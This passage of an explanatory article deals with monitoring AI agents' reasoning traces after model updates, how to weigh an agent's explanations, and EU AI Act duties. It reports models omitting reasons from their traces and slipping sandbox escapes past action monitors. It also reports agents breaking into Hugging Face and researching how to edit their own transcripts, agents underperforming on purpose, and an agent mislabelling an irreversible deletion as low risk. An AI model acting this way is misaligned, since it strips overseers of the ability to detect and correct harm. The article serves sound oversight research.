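Most of the loss came from shorter traces, which often omitted or weakened the evidence the monitor needed. Astra also produced more empty or nearly empty traces. In several tests, the gap largely closed when both models wrote long traces. It remained in a test called Destructive Actions and in one about patients' opinions in health questions. In both, a change the testers made influenced Astra's answers, but the trace gave what looked like an independent reason. This kind of omission would matter most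 for the backup folder, and asking the agent to reason for longer might not fix it.

The wording of the traces also changed. On coding tasks that created an incentive to cheat, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary restructuring of the code, while Sol was more explicit that it was bypassing a constraint. OpenAI doesn't regard this as necessarily deliberate. But a filter that searches traces for words like "bypass" could catch fewer cases after the update even if the agent behaved the same way.

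Only part of the improvement in monitoring from actions alone was real. In two tests, Astra's final answers acknowledged the planted influence more often than Sol's did. In some others, the difference came mainly from the monitor's mistakes about Sol. In the patient-opinion test, Astra's trace became less informative while its final answer became more informative. The older open-weight models in Young's study mentioned hints far more often in the trace than in the answer, but a deployer shouldn't assume the gap is as large in a new model.

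A model that is harder to monitor doesn't necessarily behave worse. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But if the flags came from a monitor that read the traces, part of the drop could reflect misbehaviour that the monitor no longer detected.

*Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the release, argues that OpenAI seems to play down how much monitorability it has lost. That seems a little harsh, since OpenAI warns that similar declines in future models would soon make it much less confident that it can detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

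OpenAI has not fully explained the change. It is fairly confident that it put no significant pressure on the traces by grading them directly, and quite confident that changes to the model's architecture don't account for the increase in control. The increase coincided with a greater ability to act or answer without written reasoning. In November 2026, OpenAI followed up with a study of the effects of pretraining (the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text), architecture and reinforcement learning. Customers usually can't see changes in these, so a new model version is reason enough to test again.

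### Harder problems without written working

The argument that hard tasks force a model to reason in text depends on which tasks are hard for that model. AISI measures this with mathematics problems that the model must answer immediately, without written working. It expresses the result as a time horizon, which is how long a person would need for problems that the model gets right half the time. In the results OpenAI published in September, the horizon was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol.

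Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* found a horizon of about three minutes for GPT-5.5 and a doubling time of roughly a year since 2019. According to a summary by MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, the median forecasts were that the horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. Astra passed 25 minutes in 2026. The comparison isn't exact, because Redwood's 43 benchmarks also covered coding, general knowledge and tool use, while AISI tested Astra on competition mathematics. AISI also noted that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. Even so, a deployer shouldn't rely on the decline being gradual.

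The server agent may therefore stop needing written reasoning for jobs that used to require it. The small models in the locked-file experiment made far fewer mistakes when they wrote out which files were locked. A much stronger model might keep track without writing anything, and an approver would then learn less from its trace about how it chose. But doing mathematics in a single step is a different skill from following a server's state through forty commands, so the deployer has to measure the need for written reasoning on the agent's own work.

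*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight of AI was likely to change. AISI expected the foundations of that oversight to erode without effective intervention. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that support monitoring were weakening, some faster than the team had anticipated.

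凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the December report, gives Astra's horizon as about 40 minutes, compared with at most about 6 for models tested earlier. These estimates are rough, since September's figure was 30.9 minutes, but either way the increase is about sevenfold or more. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their traces when instructed, though they had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. Google DeepMind acknowledged that its Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than earlier versions, so the problem isn't confined to OpenAI.

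Monitoring actions alone has become less reliable in some settings too. AISI instructed models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched only their actions. In the least protected sandbox, 45 per cent of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The 45 per cent figure excludes the 64 per cent of runs in which the model refused, and AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

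### Reasons to keep reading traces

Traces remain useful even for Astra. In OpenAI's tests, monitors with access to the trace did substantially better than monitors with access only to actions. OpenAI also found no evidence that Astra can hide reasoning it needs inside unrelated text. So if Astra needs long written reasoning to work out a harmful action, the trace is still likely to contain signs of it. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI also thinks monitoring still helps, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

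Developers may be able to reverse some of it through training. A paper from October 2026 describes training models to write more informative traces, and OpenAI is looking for training methods that encourage monitorability without encouraging concealment. But penalising a model for what its trace reveals can remove the evidence without changing the behaviour. Rewarding traces that help a monitor make correct predictions avoids the most obvious version of this problem, but it works only for behaviour that the developer can verify.

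Guan and colleagues say OpenAI's policy is to avoid strong training pressure on the traces themselves, but OpenAI has accidentally graded some models' traces during training. It investigated and concluded that the effects were unlikely to be substantial. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* broadly accepted this conclusion, and estimated that the investigation removed 80 per cent of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused.

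### After a model update

A system card can help a deployer decide what to test first. Guan and colleagues wrote that OpenAI would report monitorability results for future frontier reasoning models for as long as monitorability remains an important part of its safety strategy. They also released many of their tests so that other developers could report such results. The most relevant results are those for the reasoning effort the agent will use. For example, Astra's disadvantage was especially clear at medium effort, where its traces were much shorter than Sol's.

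The deployer should also check what the monitor could read. A score based on raw traces doesn't apply to a deployer who receives only summaries or nothing. In AISI's tests of Astra, up to 80 per cent of the reasoning summaries were missing in long simulated cybersecurity tasks. It is also useful to know the true positive and true negative rates, the results on controllability and on work without written reasoning, and whether the traces were graded during any training.

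A model may behave well in a developer's tests partly because it detects that it is being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1 per cent of samples at one high effort setting. A model's card is also worth rereading a few weeks after release, because OpenAI revised Astra's on three later dates in September.

For its own tests, the deployer needs a fixed set of saved cases, run on the old and new models with the same monitor. If the monitor is changing too, the new monitor should first reread the old agent's traces, so that the two changes don't get mixed up. Suppose the deployer collects 100 harmful and 100 harmless deletions from each model on a disposable server, and the monitor reads only the traces. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

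| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful deletions flagged | 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Harmless deletions cleared | 90 of 100 | 92 of 100 |
| g-mean² | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| Harmful deletions with an empty trace | 5 | 40 |

The 30-point fall in flagged deletions has a margin of error of about 13 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. With only 20 harmful deletions per model, the margin would be about 28 points, and the same fall would be barely distinguishable from chance.

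Assuming the monitor can't flag anything from an empty trace, it flagged 80 of the old model's 95 harmful deletions with a non-empty trace (84 per cent) and 50 of the new model's 60 (83 per cent). The traces that exist are about as informative as before, but there are fewer of them. A higher reasoning effort might recover most of the loss. If the monitor had missed more of the deletions with a trace, the deployer would need to look for omitted reasons and changes in wording.

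This comparison needs enough cases of bad behaviour to measure. In one of OpenAI's tests, a model had an incentive to underperform on purpose, and its monitorability seemed to drop late in a training run. Guan and colleagues found that the model had mostly stopped underperforming. Many of the remaining "positive" cases were ordinary mistakes, with no hidden motive that could appear in the trace.

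OpenAI now splits the runs for each problem, using 60 per cent to decide whether the planted change affects the model and the other 40 per cent to calculate the score. Using the same runs for both would favour problems on which chance had made the effect look large. If fewer than 10 per cent of the problems show an effect, OpenAI doesn't report a score.

When the deployer repeats the mention-rate test, it can split the runs in the same way, using one batch to identify the cases in which a deadline makes the new model delete the folder and a separate batch to measure how often the trace or explanation field gives the deadline as a reason. The deployer should also compare the agent's choices again with reasoning switched on and off. If approvers use the text to predict what the agent will do, the deployer should remeasure the simulation gain too. It should repeat these checks whenever the reasoning-effort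 setting or the summariser changes, even if the model's name hasn't changed.

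## Deciding how much weight the explanation gets

If the server agent's trace contains the sentence "the employee wants the backups kept, but deleting this folder is the quickest way to finish", the approver should stop the deletion at once. If the trace contains only a statement that the folder holds old files, the approver has learned much less. How much less depends on how often each kind of text accompanies harmful actions and how often it accompanies harmless ones.

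### Admissions and reassurances

In an example with invented numbers, 100 of 10,000 proposed actions are harmful. The text reveals a forbidden purpose in 40 per cent of the harmful cases. It also seems to reveal such a purpose in 0.5 per cent of the harmless cases, perhaps because the agent considered a forbidden shortcut and then dropped it.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Chance that the action is harmful |
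|---|---|---|---|
| Text reveals a forbidden purpose | 40 | 49.5 | 44.7% |
| Text is clean | 60 | 9,850.5 | 0.6% |
| All actions | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |

The last column is Bayes' rule in practice. If $H$ means that the action is harmful and $T$ is what the text shows, then

$$\frac{P(H \mid T)}{P(\text{not } H \mid T)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(T \mid H)}{P(T \mid \text{not } H)}$$

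The last fraction is the weight of the text. For a revealing text it is 0.40/0.005, or 80, because harmless actions almost never come with one. This raises the odds of harm from 1:99 to about 80:99. For a clean text the weight is 0.60/0.995, or about 0.6, which barely changes the odds because most harmful actions come with a clean text too.

A reassurance such as "removes old files no longer needed" may be even weaker evidence that an action is harmless than a clean text, meaning one with no admission in it, because an agent that has to fill in an explanation field will write something like it nearly every time. If the phrase appears in 85 per cent of harmless deletions and 80 per cent of harmful ones, seeing it lowers the chance of harm from 1 per cent to 0.94 per cent.

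Several reassurances from one agent don't count as separate evidence either. An approver who saw a clean trace, a clean explanation and a low risk label might multiply the odds by 0.6 three times and get 0.2 per cent, but that is valid only if the three texts go wrong independently. If the agent misread the inventory, all three will repeat the mistake, and the chance of harm stays near 0.6 per cent.

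### What the 40 per cent decides

Here are the same calculations with other detection rates, still with 100 harmful actions and false alarms on 0.5 per cent of the harmless ones:

| Harmful cases the text reveals | Chance of harm after a revealing text | Chance of harm after a clean text |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 0.91% |
| 40% | 45% | 0.61% |
| 80% | 62% | 0.20% |
| 95% | 66% | 0.05% |
| 99% | 67% | 0.01% |

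An admission is a strong warning even from an agent that rarely makes one. A clean text is good evidence of safety only if the agent's text reveals harm in nearly every harmful case. It would have to do so in about 90 per cent of them for a clean text to cut the chance of harm to a tenth of its earlier estimate.

Some harmful actions are honest mistakes, with no forbidden purpose for the text to reveal, and this may keep the share of harm it reveals well below 90 per cent. An agent that runs a script with a variable collision or relies on an outdated inventory can destroy data while trying to do exactly what the employee asked. If half of the 100 harmful actions are honest mistakes, a text that exposed every bad purpose would reveal only 50 per cent of them, and an action with a clean text would still have a 0.5 per cent chance of being harmful.

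The detection rate also depends on the type of harm. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), monitoring reasoning traces will miss harms that don't need complex reasoning. Deleting the wrong folder is probably one of them, so a deployer shouldn't apply a detection rate from a cybersecurity test to a clean-up job.

How much weight an admission deserves depends mainly on the false alarm rate, meaning how often a harmless action comes with a text that seems to reveal a forbidden purpose. If that rate were 5 per cent, a revealing text would raise the chance of harm to only 7.5 per cent, while the chance of harm after a clean text would hardly change. Small tests measure the rate badly. One false alarm in 200 harmless cases is compatible with a true rate of almost 3 per cent, which would lower the chance of harm after a revealing text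 from 45 per cent to about 13.

### Matching the check to the possible loss

A 0.6 per cent chance of harm may be acceptable for a cache and unacceptable for a company's accounts. If a direct check costs $c$, a harmful action costs $L$ and the chance of harm is $p$, the check is worth making when

$$pL > c$$

provided that it would find the problem. After a clean text in the example, this means checking whenever the possible loss is more than about 165 times the cost of the check. With no text at all, the threshold would be 100 times. So the explanation matters only for actions that fall between those two figures, which is a narrow band.

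A deployer can't estimate $L$ for every command, but can sort commands in advance:

| If the action turns out to be wrong | Example | What a reassuring explanation may do | What else the approver needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo, small loss | Emptying a cache that programs rebuild | Settle the matter | Occasional spot checks |
| Easy to undo, large loss | Stopping the web shop for maintenance | Prompt a closer look if it is vague or doesn't fit the command | The exact command, and a tested way to reverse it |
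| Hard to undo, small loss | Deleting last month's debugging logs | Prompt a closer look if it is vague or doesn't fit the command | A listing of the affected files |
| Hard to undo, large loss | Deleting a backup folder | Tell the approver which claims to check | A direct check of the effects before anything runs |

The deployer should sort actions by command and path. If the row were chosen using the agent's own risk label, the handling of the most dangerous actions would again depend on the agent's text.

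An admission should stop the action in every row. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* lists three responses to a flagged action: blocking it, replacing it with a safer one, or reviewing it in more depth. In the example, admissions would stop about 90 of 10,000 actions. More than half of those would be harmless, but 90 is few enough for a person to review properly.

A direct check such as a dry run would expose a path that points to the wrong folder, but it can't show whether anyone needs the files. The files may also change before the real command runs, so the software should list them again first and stop if anything differs.

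A fresh backup makes a deletion easy to undo, as long as somebody has tested restoring from it. For a clean-up job, the backup has to go on another disk, since a copy on the same disk would take up the space the deletion frees. Limited permissions work without any review. If the agent's account can delete files only in cache folders, a command to delete the backup fails, whatever explanation the agent gave and however tired the approver was.

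### Deciding on the backup folder

Suppose that recreating the data in the backup folder would take 200 hours and looking for a second copy takes two minutes. With a 0.6 per cent chance of harm, approving without looking loses about 73 minutes on average. The explanation could justify skipping the check only if such explanations revealed more than 98 per cent of harmful deletions, and no published test suggests that a one-line explanation comes close to that.

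The software looked for a second copy and found none. The employee now knows that this particular command would destroy the only copy and that nobody could undo it, so the general rates no longer matter much and the employee should refuse.

Refusal alone isn't enough, because the disk is still 97 per cent full and a full disk can bring the server down. The employee can let the agent empty the cache now and tell it to copy the backup folder to the archive. The software should then compare checksums (short codes computed from each file's contents) for all 14,210 files, and someone should restore a few files as a test. After that, the employee can approve one command for that exact path. The folder's owner could also check the agent's claim that nobody needs the files.

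If the software had found a matching copy in the first place, the employee could have approved the same command with the same explanation. If the software had been unable to reach the archive, the employee should have assumed there was no copy. The deployer should also change the set-up so that deletions the agent labels "low" risk require approval, because the agent gave that label to an irreversible deletion.

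### What to record

The record should let someone who wasn't there reconstruct both the action and the approval. For the action, the deployer should save the employee's request, what the agent had read, the exact command, the model version and the reasoning-effort setting. The deployer should also label each piece of the agent's text as, for example, a raw trace or a provider's summary, and note whether the agent wrote it before or after the command. For the approval, the record should include what was on the approver's screen, the results and times of any checks, the decision, the reason for it and what happened afterwards. The deployer should keep the same record whether the action was approved or refused.

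The record should separate what the agent claimed from what other software established. To someone reading it six months later, "second copy exists (checksums matched, 14:40)" is much stronger evidence than "second copy exists (agent)".

The agent must not be able to edit any of this. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes METR's finding that the agents researched how to "spoof, edit, or delete their own transcripts" because they believed that a scorer would read them. METR found successful small-scale alterations in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, and couldn't rule out better ones that it had missed. Sending each entry straight to storage that the agent's account can't write to would prevent the simplest tampering.

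A deployer also may not be able to question the model later. METR had no access to the main model involved in the incident, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers didn't either. A deployer can replay a saved state only while someone still runs the model.

### What EU law requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. These are mostly systems for the sensitive uses listed in its Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and systems in products covered by the safety laws in its Annex I. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of these duties, partly because the technical standards were late. The dates now stand as follows:

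| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Providers | Deployers can interpret the system's output and use it appropriately | 2 December 2027 (Annex III); 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| 14 | Providers, with some measures left to deployers | People can oversee the system effectively, override it and stop it | The same dates |
| 26 | Deployers | Competent people oversee the system, and the deployer monitors it and keeps its logs | The same dates |
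| 86 | Deployers | People affected by certain decisions can get an explanation | 2 August 2026 (Annex III only), though see below |

An ordinary clean-up agent is unlikely to be high-risk. Even in critical infrastructure, Annex III covers only safety components, and under the 2026 regulation, systems meant solely for purposes such as automation or performance optimisation don't count as safety components. An agent that ranks job applicants is more likely to be high-risk.

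Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output, and it requires the provider to supply instructions for use. It doesn't require a reasoning trace, or require explanations to be faithful. According to aai-institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, explainability techniques can supply some of the information those instructions need. A provider could serve the article's purpose much better by publishing mention rates than by adding a field of fluent reasons.

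Article 14 is more relevant to the problems with human approval. It requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A screen that shows only a command and the agent's own reassurance would serve that aim badly, because people catch few of the dangerous commands on such screens.

Under Article 26, a deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*, a law firm's summary, adds that deployers must tell workers before using a high-risk system in the workplace and tell people when such a system is used in decisions about them.

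Article 86 gives a person the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. It covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Critical infrastructure is exempt. The article is not in the postponed chapters, so it applies from 2 August 2026, the general date in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, a copy of the amended timetable.

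Probably no one can use the right yet, because it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are among those postponed to December 2027. Systems already on the market by then are also exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Deployers will also have to wait for detailed guidance. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had been published.

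European data protection law already goes further in one respect. *The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes how a mobile operator refused a woman in Austria a contract of ten euros a month after an automated credit assessment. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her personal data. The word "actually" suggests that the explanation must be faithful to how the decision was made. In the loan experiment described earlier, a sentence about religion changed some of Claude Sonnet 4's decisions, while the reasoning in its traces was about debt and credit history. A lender that copied such a trace into a rejection letter would give the applicant a plausible account of a procedure that the model may not have followed.

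### Does accountability depend on monitoring?

In *Suspicious Minds*, published in the legal publication Lawfare in November 2026, Cullen O'Keefe and Winter argue that AI which people can't monitor undermines accountability, and that people must still be able to scrutinise AI as it becomes more capable. They begin with the Hugging Face break-in, which they call a conspiracy by OpenAI's agents, and with similar incidents at Anthropic and Google. Their argument also applies to a newer case, Astra, which can do some of its reasoning outside the usual written sequence, according to reports relayed in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026).

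The break-in supports them in two ways. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, and according to Henry, their evidence was about 1,300 transcripts and a message board the agents had used. Without readable reasoning, they would have had a list of commands and far less idea of what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI also says that its trace monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. This is a company's estimate of its own product's performance, but it is specific.

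However, the monitor wasn't running. Oversight failed because nobody read the agents' reasoning in time, though it was readable. We can hold a company responsible for leaving a monitor off without knowing what the model was thinking.

mortoray (2026), in *Why aren't AI companies being charged for hacking?*, pushes this point much further. The programmer behind the blog argues that the break-ins followed foreseeably from deliberate design choices, and that this is enough to establish criminal intent. The conclusion is too strong, because foreseeing that something might happen is often closer to recklessness or negligence than to intending it. But the first half of the argument holds up. If a deployer gives an agent permission to delete the only backup and doesn't check for a copy, the permission settings show what the deployer did wrong, even if the agent's trace is empty.

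The loss of monitoring could matter most in criminal law. *Who Goes to Jail When AI Kills?* (Sentinel Intelligence, 2026) says that under current law almost nobody would be criminally responsible if a rogue AI attacked a power grid, because the most suitable offences require proof of intent and a developer will seldom have meant harm. A readable trace wouldn't fix this, since it is evidence about the agent, not the developer's state of mind. It might still help to show that a developer had seen warnings and ignored them. Sentinel Intelligence looks instead to no-fault schemes, such as New Zealand's accident compensation, which pay victims without requiring proof of who was to blame.

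No-fault payments would compensate the company for its lost accounts, but they wouldn't show whether the agent had misread the inventory or knowingly ignored an instruction to keep the backups. Those two causes need different repairs, and the trace may be the only evidence that distinguishes them. O'Keefe and Winter therefore make a stronger case about explaining an agent's conduct than about holding its deployer responsible. A deployer that can't find out why an agent acts as it does has a reason to give the agent fewer permissions, and a court could reasonably ask why the deployer didn't.
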